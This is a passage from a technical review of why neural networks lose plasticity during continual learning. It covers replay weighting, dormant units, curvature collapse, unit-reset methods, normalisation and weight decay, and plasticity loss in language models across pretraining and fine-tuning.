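and the agent selects it with a probability proportional to this weight. Typical settings are w_min = 0.1 and T = 80,000 steps. In a full buffer of one million steps, the newest step is then about 7.6 times as likely to enter a batch as under uniform sampling. The newest 80,000 steps make up about 31 percent of the training data instead of 8 percent.

This raised SAC's average score from 190 to 229 on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to run. The improvement over uniform sampling ranged from 17 to 30 percent across three replay ratios. When Wu and colleagues favoured old data instead, gradients became smaller and scores fell, consistent with their argument.

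Recent data may also help because they show the situations that the agent's current behaviour leads to. Another of the paper's theorems bounds the agent's shortfall by its errors in those situations and in the ones the best behaviour would lead to. Training on more relevant data could therefore improve scores even if the network's ability to learn is unchanged.

Squaring the term 1 − age/T lowered the average score to 133, well below the score with uniform sampling. This drop is hard to explain by gradient size alone, because new experience would still have much more influence than under uniform sampling. With the same T and w_min and a full buffer, the newest 80,000 steps would make up about 24 percent of the training data.

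## Thousands of image tasks in a row: rival explanations and resets

A game-playing agent's score can fall because it collects worse data, even if its network learns as well as ever. Image tasks avoid this ambiguity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues built a long sequence of such tasks, called Continual ImageNet, from a well-known collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses.

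The 1,000 classes form about half a million possible pairs, so the tasks need not get harder over time. For each pair, the network trained for 250 passes over 1,200 small photographs, or 3,000 steps with batches of 100, and then classified 200 new photographs. Before the next pair, the researchers set the weights leading to the two output scores to zero and kept all the others.

Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden units. Each class appears in about four of the 2,000 tasks, so if earlier learning had any effect, it should have helped. With the largest of the three learning rates in the main comparison, accuracy was highest on the first two tasks but eventually fell below the linear network's. With the two smaller rates, accuracy rose at first but ended only slightly above the linear network's.

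Resetting the output weights to zero before each new task makes the network start by giving both classes a probability of about 0.5. The initial error on each image is therefore about 0.5, whether the task is the second or the 2,000th. Unlike the networks that had memorised random labels, this network has no confident wrong answers to unlearn. So the decline must come from changes that earlier tasks left in the hidden layers, and starting each task with an error of the usual size did not repair them.

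A network can also lose accuracy on new photographs because it generalises worse. But Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, found that error on the training data also rose over 500 tasks of the same kind. At least part of the problem is therefore that the network becomes harder to train.

Dohare and colleagues also ran tests that needed less compute, using handwritten digits and shuffling the pixels in a new way for each task. Accuracy declined whether the shuffle changed every 10,000 images or every million. It also declined in networks with layers of 100 units and, more slowly, in networks with layers of 10,000.

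### Symptoms that fail as sole causes

As the networks got worse in the digit tests, up to 25 percent of the units died over 800 tasks, the average weight grew, and the effective rank of the features fell. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns the units' activities contain. Any of these changes could plausibly slow learning.

Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested whether such symptoms accompany lost plasticity in every setting. They trained 128 DQN agents on image classification recast as a simple game, then measured how well each network could fit random targets. Weight size, the rank of the weight matrices, feature rank and the number of dead units each correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. For example, larger weights correlated with lost plasticity on small photographs, but weakly with better plasticity on digits.

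A reversal like this rules out a symptom as the only cause of plasticity loss in every setting. Dead units could still do real damage in some settings, even if something else matters more in others. The correlations were also weak throughout.

Lewandowski and colleagues looked for counterexamples by changing only the activation function. Their networks learned 1,280 digit images whose labels they shuffled for each task. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity, while tanh and purely linear ones did not. The average size of the weight updates rose in the leaky ReLU network even as it got worse, so its weights had not stopped moving. Dormancy could not account for the decline in both the ReLU and the leaky ReLU networks. Feature rank fell in the tanh network, which kept learning well, and weight size also wrongly predicted a decline in networks that had none. (On the full set of digits,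 tanh networks lost plasticity too.)

The update sizes in the leaky ReLU network refute the idea that the weights stop moving. But the gradient at the start of each task did shrink over the sequence, so weak gradients just after a switch may still contribute to the loss of plasticity.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested feature rank more directly by adding a penalty that keeps the features diverse. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both the rank and the error rose. Theory also suggests that a network can stop learning while its feature rank is high. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which no batch changes any weight, yet with 100 inputs the features would have an effective rank of 98, because the network can distinguish nearly all the inputs except the two it gets wrong.

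A network can even have small weights because much of it has stopped learning. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) compared eight training methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that the network receives five classes at a time. The methods that left the most dormant units also left the smallest weights. Weight decay easily explains this, since it shrinks a dead unit's incoming weights while no gradient counteracts it.

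### Losing directions of curvature

The symptoms are properties of the network, but how fast it learns also depends on the shape of the loss around its weights. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction, so moving them in a direction with no curvature leaves the gradient unchanged.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that networks lose plasticity because the loss on a new task curves in fewer and fewer directions. To count these directions, they add up the curvatures from largest to smallest until they reach 99 percent of the total. If the curvatures are 10, 5, 0.05 and 0.05, the first two are enough, so the count is 2.

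Computing every curvature of a large network is impractical, so researchers use the gradients of individual examples to estimate how many directions the loss curves in. If all examples push the weights along the same line, the estimate is 1, however large the gradients are. On four image benchmarks, this estimate tended to fall when plasticity did. Making the networks wider or deeper only delayed the decline.

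Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, developed the idea further. Spectral collapse is their name for the state in which a few directions keep their curvature and most of the rest become nearly flat. They analyse a simplified ReLU network in which each unit's pattern of on and off stays fixed. The errors on a task then split into independent patterns, such as "too high on every cat", and each pattern shrinks at its own speed:

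error left after K steps = (1 − ηλ)ᴷ · starting error

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's curvature. The gradient's size is the square root of the sum, over all patterns, of each pattern's λ times its squared error.

Suppose there are only two patterns, the learning rate is 0.01, and each task lasts 1,000 steps. The curvatures are 50 and 1 early in the sequence, and 50 and 0.01 after the collapse.

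| Network | Errors in the two patterns | Gradient size at the switch | Squared error left after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 and 1 | 7.1 | almost none |
| Collapsed | 1 and 1 | 7.1 | 41% |
| Collapsed | 10 and 10 | 71 | 41% |
| Collapsed | 1 and 0 | 7.1 | almost none |
| Collapsed | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 82% |

The first two rows have very different outcomes despite nearly the same gradient, because the first pattern supplies almost all of the gradient in both. Making the signal ten times stronger does not change the share of the error that remains. The outcome depends on which patterns the new errors belong to. If they all belong to the first pattern, the collapsed network learns the task as well as the early one did.

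Raising the learning rate helps little, because above 0.04 each step would overshoot so far on the first pattern that its error would grow. The example also reconciles the findings that trained networks have a sharper loss and that they lose curvature. Sharpness is the largest curvature, which limits the learning rate. The smaller curvatures determine how long the remaining errors last at that rate.

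Training itself appears to make the loss sharper. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on changing targets with a copy whose weights took random steps of the same length. The largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network, and the gradients of different examples began to conflict only in that network. Distance from the starting weights could not explain the difference.

In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, the collapse appeared at the start of tasks that the network then failed to learn. They prove that shuffling the pixels leaves the geometry unchanged for very wide versions of their simplified network, so the shuffles themselves do not cause the collapse. But with squared error, the curvatures in this simplified network never change during training, so the model can be used to describe the effects of a collapse but not to explain how it arises.

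Collapse may also be more a summary of the earlier explanations than a rival to them. Slightly changing a dead unit's incoming weights does not change the loss, so each of those weights adds a flat direction. Prakash and colleagues regard the symptoms as aspects of one phenomenon. The curvature account adds a reason why learning can be slow even when few units are dead.

### Predicting which network will learn

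If loss of curvature is the main cause, it ought to predict which networks will learn. Wang and colleagues tested this in small networks, along with a measure of their own called optimization readiness. It multiplies the strength of the gradient by its reliability:

readiness = (G / loss) · G / (G + V)

G is the squared size of the average gradient on the new task, and V measures how much the gradient varies between random batches. If G is 4, the loss is 2 and V is 12, the strength is 2 and the reliability is 0.25, so the readiness is 0.5. If the gradient didn't vary between batches, the readiness would be 2. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the fraction of the loss removed by one training step is at least a constant times the readiness.

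They then tested how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks would improve more over 100 steps. On digits with shuffled pixels, readiness was right for 90 percent of pairs, feature rank for 87 percent and the number of curvature directions for 72 percent. On a regression task whose inputs change slowly, readiness was right for 98 percent, feature rank for 70 percent and the number of curvature directions for 75 percent. So the loss of curvature directions may accompany the decline without being a good guide to how fast a particular network will learn.

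Readiness seems to get most of its advantage from using the new task's labels. In the one-step test on pictures of clothing, it was right for 97.1 percent of pairs, barely above the 96.5 percent for squared gradient size alone. This fits the idea that a weak gradient at the switch slows learning, but only over short stretches of training. Continual ImageNet allows 3,000 steps per task, which is long enough for the nearly flat directions in the table to matter.

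*Local Redundancy* (2026) takes another approach, basing its measure on how far the loss falls when a network fits random labels, much like the probe tasks described earlier. In transfer between time-series tasks, choosing the saved network that scored highest on this measure gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest validation loss.

### Replacing the units that contribute least

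Whichever explanation is best, an engineer can try to restore some of the variety that a random start provides. Dohare and colleagues do this with continual backpropagation, which Joudaki and colleagues switched on in their long run. It is ordinary gradient training, except that it occasionally replaces the unit that contributes least.

After each training step, the rule does the following in every hidden layer:

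1. It adds one to each unit's age.
2. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of the unit's contribution to the next layer:

   utility ← 0.99 · utility + 0.01 · |activity| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

3. It finds the mature units, those older than a threshold such as 100 steps.
4. It adds the number of mature units times a small replacement rate to a counter.
5. If the counter exceeds 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility, draws new random incoming weights for it, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the counter.

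With 512 mature units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the counter grows by about 0.005 per step, so the rule replaces one unit roughly every 200 steps. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so its utility is zero too. Without the age threshold, the rule would keep replacing the same unit before it could learn anything.

Utility accounts for a unit's outgoing weights as well as its activity, while ReDo's score uses only activity. A unit with an activity of 5 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.01 contributes 0.05, and one with an activity of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5 contributes 1. ReDo would keep the first unit because it is active, but continual backpropagation would replace it because it contributes little.

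The gradient formulas suggest why this helps. A unit contributes little when its activity or its outgoing weights are small. Small activity shrinks the gradient for the outgoing weights, and small outgoing weights shrink the gradient for the incoming weights. If the activity is small, replacing the unit with one that has ordinary activity immediately gives the outgoing weights a gradient.

On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation kept its accuracy and did best of the methods Dohare and colleagues compared. When they added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time, the ordinary network's accuracy ended 5 percent below that of a network retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed this gap and left almost no dead units. It also helped a simulated ant walk when the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. The standard agent walked well until the first change, then kept getting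 worse. For the ant task, the researchers added slight weight decay because continual backpropagation was otherwise very sensitive to its settings.

In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with weight decay, which contains no randomness, kept improving for at least 5,000 Continual ImageNet tasks. Their conclusion that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent lacks is therefore too strong.

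In an experiment by Joudaki and colleagues, a rising loss began to fall after they switched to continual backpropagation. This is better evidence that replacing units can reverse a decline, not only prevent one. The result fits their theorems on dead and copied units, because a reset can move the weights out of traps that gradient descent cannot leave. Low utility identifies dead units well but not copies, because two identical units with large outgoing weights both have high utility.

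Farias and Jozefiak developed self-normalized resets (SNR), a practical rule, alongside their theorems on a single ReLU unit. SNR resets a unit when its current inactive period is longer than nearly all of its earlier ones. Robine and colleagues describe the rule as a percentile test on the gaps between a unit's active moments.

Suppose one unit is active on a random half of its inputs and another on a random 1 percent. Only about one in a million of the first unit's gaps between activations lasts longer than 20 inputs. For the second unit, gaps become that rare only beyond about 1,375 inputs. A fixed limit of 20 would constantly reset the second unit even though nothing is wrong with it, while a fixed limit of 1,375 would delay resetting the first unit far longer than necessary if it died.

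### When resets leave more units dormant

Resets do not always reduce the number of dormant units. In the comparison by Robine and colleagues, ReDo ended the CIFAR-100 sequence with 62.3 percent of units dormant, compared with 50.0 percent without any remedy. Shrink and Perturb, which slightly shrinks all weights and adds random noise at each step, ended with 19.5 percent. No other method exceeded 5 percent. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the late tasks of each sequence.

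| Method | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| ReDo | 81.7 | 72.7 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 88.3 | 75.5 |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8 | 76.7 |
| Pull towards the initial weights | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| Firing-rate control | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| New network for each set of classes | not tested | 76.6 |

ReDo checked for dormant units every 100 steps on CIFAR-100, so unless its checks missed some, many of the units it reset must have quickly become dormant again. One possible reason is the network's batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's weighted sum and then adds a learned shift. If that shift is strongly negative and the reset leaves it in place, the unit starts out dormant whatever its incoming weights are. Robine and colleagues did not test this.

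On Continual ImageNet, ReDo removed most of the silent units but still learned much less well than continual backpropagation. Many of its units had become active on 75 to 95 percent of images, which a count of dormant units does not detect. Being active so often made them almost linear, like the units that became active on every image under new random labels.

Robine and colleagues therefore track each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs on which its weighted sum is positive. They measure how much information the unit's on or off state carries. A unit that fires half the time carries 1 bit per input, one that fires 2 percent of the time carries 0.14 bits, and one that always fires carries none.

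Their remedy, firing-rate control, adds an adjustable offset to each weighted sum. After each batch, the offset rises by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below the target range and falls by 0.001 if the rate is above it. The rule doesn't use the gradient, so it can also adjust a dead unit. The earlier dead unit had the weighted sum x − 2. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the offset reaches 1.5 after about 1,500 batches, and the unit is then active on half of its inputs. The unit keeps its incoming weights, which a reset would discard.

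Controlling firing rates with a target of 50 percent gave the best results in the table. On Continual ImageNet, though, this control added only about one point to the 88.8 percent that the network already reached with batch normalisation and weight decay. The gain was still consistent, because every method faced the same ten task sequences.

For some units, the ideal firing rate is not 50 percent. The best network on Continual ImageNet used a form of layer normalisation with weight decay and reached 91.2 percent accuracy. Its units had firing rates spread over the whole range, and forcing them all to 50 percent lowered accuracy by half a point.

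### What a reset discards

Robine and colleagues object that resets can destroy features the network has learned. They did not measure this, and neither main benchmark is designed to measure it. Continual ImageNet never tests the network on earlier pairs of classes, and the output weights are reinitialized for every task. In the CIFAR-100 sequence, the network keeps training on all the classes it has seen, so it can relearn whatever a reset removes.

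The definition of utility suggests that knowledge of classes that no longer appear is most at risk. The running average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. If a unit responds only to a class that no longer appears, its utility falls to less than 1 percent of its former value within 500 steps, and the unit becomes a candidate for replacement even if it was essential to recognising that class. SNR has the same weakness, because such a unit stays inactive for an unusually long time. Both rules replace units that the current task does not need, but the network may need some of them to remember an old task.

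Setting the outgoing weights to zero keeps the new unit from affecting the network's output at first. The reset still removes the old unit's contribution, which is small on recent data but may be large on older data.

The CIFAR-100 results indirectly test whether past learning still helps. Continual backpropagation finished 0.05 points above networks trained from scratch on the same classes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so its earlier training gave it no clear advantage or disadvantage at the end. Firing-rate control finished 1.36 points above the fresh networks, and Robine and colleagues take results above that baseline as a sign of useful transfer. But the fresh networks were trained without firing-rate control, which might have improved them too, so some of the difference may not come from retained knowledge.

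Replacing the whole network discards the most learning, and it only works if the old data are still available for retraining. The gradual methods exist largely to avoid these problems.

### Layer normalisation and weight decay

Two common training techniques preserve plasticity without deleting any unit. Layer normalisation takes the weighted sums in a layer, subtracts their average from each one and divides by their spread. It usually then multiplies each result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Weight decay instead keeps the weights small.

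The two techniques address different problems, but normalisation creates one that weight decay can solve by limiting how large the weights grow. If all the weights into a normalised layer grow tenfold, the output stays the same because normalisation divides out the increase. A step of a given length then changes the output a tenth as much, so the gradient is a tenth as large. The weights are also ten times larger, so under plain gradient descent their relative change per step is a hundred times smaller. A network can therefore have a large error and tiny gradients even if no units are dead.

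Even with normalisation, the learned shift can make a unit inactive on almost all inputs. If a unit's normalised sums follow a standard normal distribution, a shift of −3 leaves it active on only about 0.1 percent of inputs. Dohare and colleagues expected a related kind of normalisation to prevent dead units, but saw them appear after about 200 digit tasks.

Which technique works better alone depends on the test. Lyle and colleagues compared several remedies by measuring how well agents could still fit random targets. Layer normalisation was among the most effective. Weight decay helped less, but they tested only one strength of it and may have underestimated its effect. Adding layer normalisation to a DQN agent also raised its scores across 57 Atari games, although they could not be certain that improved plasticity caused the gain.

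Robine and colleagues tuned the strength of weight decay and got the opposite order on Continual ImageNet. Networks scored 79.0 percent with no remedy, 87.2 percent with layer normalisation alone and 88.6 percent with weight decay alone. Combining the two in the usual way gave 87.1 percent, no better than normalisation alone. Removing the learned scale and shift raised the combination to the 91.2 percent mentioned above. This fits the idea that the learned shift was pushing units out of their useful range, but they removed scale and shift together, so the result doesn't isolate the shift's effect.

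Researchers also disagree about whether weight decay alone is enough. Prakash and colleagues found that it preserved plasticity on three benchmarks but failed on Continual ImageNet, where it had worked for Dohare and colleagues over thousands of tasks. Robine and colleagues report that they had to exempt biases and normalisation parameters from the decay to get strong results. This exemption cannot be the whole explanation for the conflicting results, because they note that the original Continual ImageNet code did not include it.

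Prakash and colleagues' remedy combines weight decay with a reward for diverse features, and networks trained with it kept their plasticity on all four benchmarks. The reward alone failed on all four, which agrees with the finding that a high feature rank is not enough to preserve plasticity. Layer normalisation with weight decay did well on three benchmarks and failed on digits with shuffled pixels. However, Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that nearly the same combination kept networks learning through 200 complete redraws of random labels.

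## Language models trained through repeated changes of data

Most language models already use layer normalisation and weight decay, which often preserved plasticity on image tasks, but these models can still lose plasticity. Their design affects where to look for the cause. Nearly all are transformers, networks that predict the next token of a text. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at each layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, and ordinary hidden units, which process each token separately.

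Heads and units add their results to the list instead of replacing it. For a layer with one hidden unit, this residual connection gives

output = x + a · φ(w·x)

A residual connection adds a unit's input x to its output, so if the unit is dead, the derivative of the sum with respect to x is 1 and earlier layers still get a gradient. The dead unit's incoming weight gets none. Layer normalisation rescales x before it reaches the attention heads and units, so low activity in one layer does not necessarily weaken activity in the next. Many models also use GeLU, whose slope is seldom exactly zero, so their units tend to become nearly inactive rather than dead.

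### How an attention head falls idle

An attention head scores each token so far and uses softmax to convert the scores into shares of attention. It outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares. If nearly all the attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, often the first token, the head adds almost nothing.

When a head attends to two tokens, the first token's share of attention, p, changes with the gap between their scores at the rate p(1 − p). The scores are products of two sets of weights, so doubling both sets quadruples the gap. The rate is 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.018 at a gap of 4, and about 0.0000001 at a gap of 16. This rate multiplies the gradient for the weights that set the scores, so a head that has collapsed onto one token gets little gradient there even when the error is large. The rate is highest, at 0.25, when attention is split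 evenly, so a head with diffuse attention may contribute little and still be able to learn.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues describe a loop that keeps attention heads dormant. Attention to the first token shrinks that token's value vector, and the smaller vector increases attention to the token. They derived this for small transformers and observed it during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. But whether a head is dormant can depend on the input. One head in Llama 2 was dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code, so a change of data could activate it before any weight changed.

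Idle heads are also common in models that work well. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, examined 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could silence more than 12 percent of the heads, chosen anew for each input, while keeping accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test within 1 percent. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) hardly changed how the heads behaved, so it apparently put few idle heads to use, although the models may not have needed them.

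### Cycling through eight languages

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. Each task was 5 billion tokens in one language. Each cycle went through English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and training ran for up to 48 cycles.

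After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it. They measured plasticity by the area under the copy's loss curve, which is smaller if the loss falls sooner. At every change of language, they cleared Adam's running averages and raised the learning rate gradually from zero to its full value, so outdated averages and a leftover small learning rate cannot explain the results.

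The larger models at first learned Vietnamese better over successive cycles, presumably because the other languages helped. Eventually the trend reversed in every model. The researchers added probes after Chinese and German and smoothed the results to find out more precisely when the reversal happened. Chinese and German affected Vietnamese about as much as Russian did.

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks before decline began | Tokens seen by then | Tokens per parameter |
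|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

For a model with P parameters, their best fit is

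tasks before decline = 0.000013 · P^0.83

By this formula, a model ten times as large keeps its plasticity 6.7 times as long. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size delays the loss of plasticity but cannot prevent it, and that each added parameter delays it less than the one before.

The delay is clear, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent was estimated from eight models, with a standard error of 0.10, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, the value at which the delay would grow in proportion to size.

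The changes were also small. The 314-million-parameter model improved on its result from the first probe by a little over 1.5 percent before declining. A model starts to decline when it begins to learn Vietnamese less well than it did at its best, but it may still learn better than a fresh model for a long time afterwards.

Liu and Mou's image experiments suggested that gradual changes protect plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues removed the changes altogether by training their three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three still declined eventually, so the decline does not require abrupt switches. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first probe result after 475 billion tokens with the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens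 with the mixture and after 40 billion with alternating languages.

### Dormant layers and collapsed heads

To look for the cause, the researchers counted dormant units in three of the models, using a threshold of 1 percent. Over 95 percent of the units became dormant in the eighth of nine layers of the 53-million-parameter model, as did nearly 80 percent in the tenth of eleven layers of the 106-million-parameter model.

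These figures could reflect strong growth in a few units rather than a decline in the rest. If 95 percent of a layer's units have at most 1 percent of the layer's average activity, the other 5 percent must average about 20 times the layer's average. Growth in those few units raises the average, so all the others could count as dormant even if their own activity had not changed.

The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three. Its learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant units did not rise, so the decline does not require a growing share of dormant units. Such growth may still have contributed to the decline in the two larger models. Resetting the dormant units in those models and repeating the Vietnamese probe would test this, but the researchers only took measurements.

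Large weights are not a general explanation for the loss of plasticity either. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning got worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew during the first seven cycles while learning improved.

For attention heads, the researchers measured entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. They called a head "lazy" if its entropy was above 90 percent of the maximum, about the entropy of an even spread over 500 tokens, and "collapsed" if it was below 10 percent, about that of an even split between two tokens.

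Neither the number of collapsed heads nor the number of lazy heads consistently tracked the loss of plasticity. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one, although both lost plasticity. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model but after it had begun in the 12-million-parameter one. Sometimes most of the heads in a layer changed together. The ninth layer of the 53-million-parameter model collapsed for several cycles and later recovered, so continued training can undo a collapse. The measurements do not show what triggered the recovery.

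### Shakespeare with a shuffled vocabulary

Farias and Jozefiak did test interventions, in a much smaller transformer with one layer, two heads and 256 ReLU units. They trained it on 32,768 tokens of *The Tempest* and shuffled which token stood for which for each of 500 tasks. The text's structure stayed the same, but the network had to relearn what every token meant. They compared their reset rule, SNR, with weight decay. The table gives the average loss at the end of a task.

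| Method | First 50 tasks | Last 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| SNR | 1.73 | 3.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Weight decay and SNR | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Weight decay on attention only | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay on attention only, and SNR | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Resets alone barely helped because they replace hidden units, while much of the damage was in the attention heads. Without weight decay, the attention weights kept growing and the heads' entropy collapsed, as the two-token calculation predicts. Applying weight decay to the attention weights alone was enough for the network to improve over the sequence. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the collapse impaired learning, although weight decay could also have helped in other ways.

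Dead units still mattered once the attention weights were controlled. When Farias and Jozefiak made the network 16 times larger and gave each task nearly eight times as much text, the share of inactive units under ordinary weight decay rose from 0.06 to 32.9 percent. Adding SNR almost eliminated them and lowered the final loss from 0.41 to 0.33. The larger network also trained for longer on each task, so the experiment does not show that size alone caused the increase.

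### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Most language models go through one large change of data, from general pretraining to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved during pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before fine-tuning but worse after it, by up to 3 percent on instruction following and about 2 percent on a science test. They found no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

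Small gradients are an unlikely explanation, because the models had become more sensitive to changes in their weights. In smaller models, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and it did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. When they chose the best learning rate for each model, long pretraining hurt performance on the new task in only some cases. In others, the model learned the new task well but lost more of its general ability.

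Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for this damage:

rise in the old loss ≈ ½ · curvature · (distance the weights move)²

Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 4 in the direction of fine-tuning. If the weights move by 0.5, the old loss rises by 0.5. If the curvature triples, the same movement raises the old loss by 1.5, and the weights can move only 0.29 before it rises by 0.5. A sensitive model can therefore adapt slowly even though its gradients are large enough, because its engineers have to use small steps.

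Lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining seems to be an important cause of this sensitivity. It usually improves the pretrained model, but it also lets the weights settle where the loss is more sharply curved. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, followed a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. The model's estimated sharpness was steady during that period and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. They describe such models as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones, which is nearly the opposite of losing plasticity.

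Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, deliberately varied the learning rate schedule. Before fine-tuning, models trained at a constant learning rate scored below the best alternatives, by 1.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.8 points at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. In the smaller model, lowering the rate made the loss two to three times as sharp. Yano and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model separately, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

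Lowering the learning rate may not be the only cause. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended pretraining at a rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. The final rate alone cannot explain this difference, though longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

Watts and colleagues reduced the sensitivity directly with a method that computes each gradient at slightly disturbed weights, which favours regions where the loss is flat. Using it for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent, and reduced the damage from rounding each weight to 4 bits by 40 percent. Rounding involves no learning, so the method must have made the weights more robust in general.

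Weight decay during pretraining also affects fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. The models that did best after fine-tuning had been pretrained with decay strengths of 0.3 to 1.0, higher than the usual 0.1. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a strength of 0.3 gave a worse pretrained model than 0.1 but a better fine-tuned one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, so stronger decay might have postponed the decline they saw.

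### Raising the learning rate again

Pretraining usually ends at a very low learning rate. If training resumes on new data at that rate, the model will learn slowly even if its gradients are normal, and an observer could mistake this for lost plasticity. Engineers therefore often raise the rate again. *FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to reinitialise weights between phases of training. In its language-model experiments, the first phase ends at a rate of 0.00006. The rate then restarts from zero and climbs back to its original peak of 0.0006 over the first tenth of the second phase.

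Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the loss curves of models that moved from general web text to more specialised text. The formula predicts that a higher peak learning rate in the second phase speeds up learning of the new text but raises the loss on the old. In their experiments, models whose rate had fallen less during the first phase reached a lower loss on the new text, whether or not the rate rose again, so raising the rate did not fully undo the effect of having lowered it.

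Some engineers avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant between datasets and lowering it only when they need a finished model. The rate they choose still affects how much the model forgets. In tests without old data mixed in, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports much less forgetting at 0.0000375 than at 0.000112.

### Telling the causes apart

Small gradients, a small learning rate and sensitive weights can all make adaptation slow, but they call for different remedies.

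| Cause | Gradient on the new data | What an ordinary step does | Effect of a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | Small despite a large error | Changes the output very little | Helps unless the gradients are zero |
| Small learning rate | Ordinary | Works well, but the current steps are too small | Restores the speed |
| Sensitive weights | Ordinary or large | Damages old abilities or overshoots | Makes the damage worse |

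Adam makes it harder to distinguish the effects of small gradients from those of a small learning rate, because it rescales gradients that are small but steady. Growing weights make this harder still, because in a normalised layer they make each step smaller relative to the weights, even with Adam. The effective learning rate then falls even though the learning rate setting has not changed.

The decline over the language cycles does not fit any row well. The learning rate returned to its full value for every task, so it was not small. It also stayed constant after each warm-up, so the sharpening that follows a falling rate should not have occurred. The researchers did not report the size of the gradients or the sharpness of the loss during the Vietnamese probes, and those measurements would be the most direct way to narrow down the cause.

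### From small models to large ones

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extend their formula to larger models, predicting that decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion at 7 billion. They note that this agrees with Springer and colleagues, who saw harm in the smaller OLMo model beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens and none in the larger one up to 3 trillion. This agreement only weakly supports the formula, because much of the harm in OLMo was forgetting and OLMo's learning rate was falling during pretraining.

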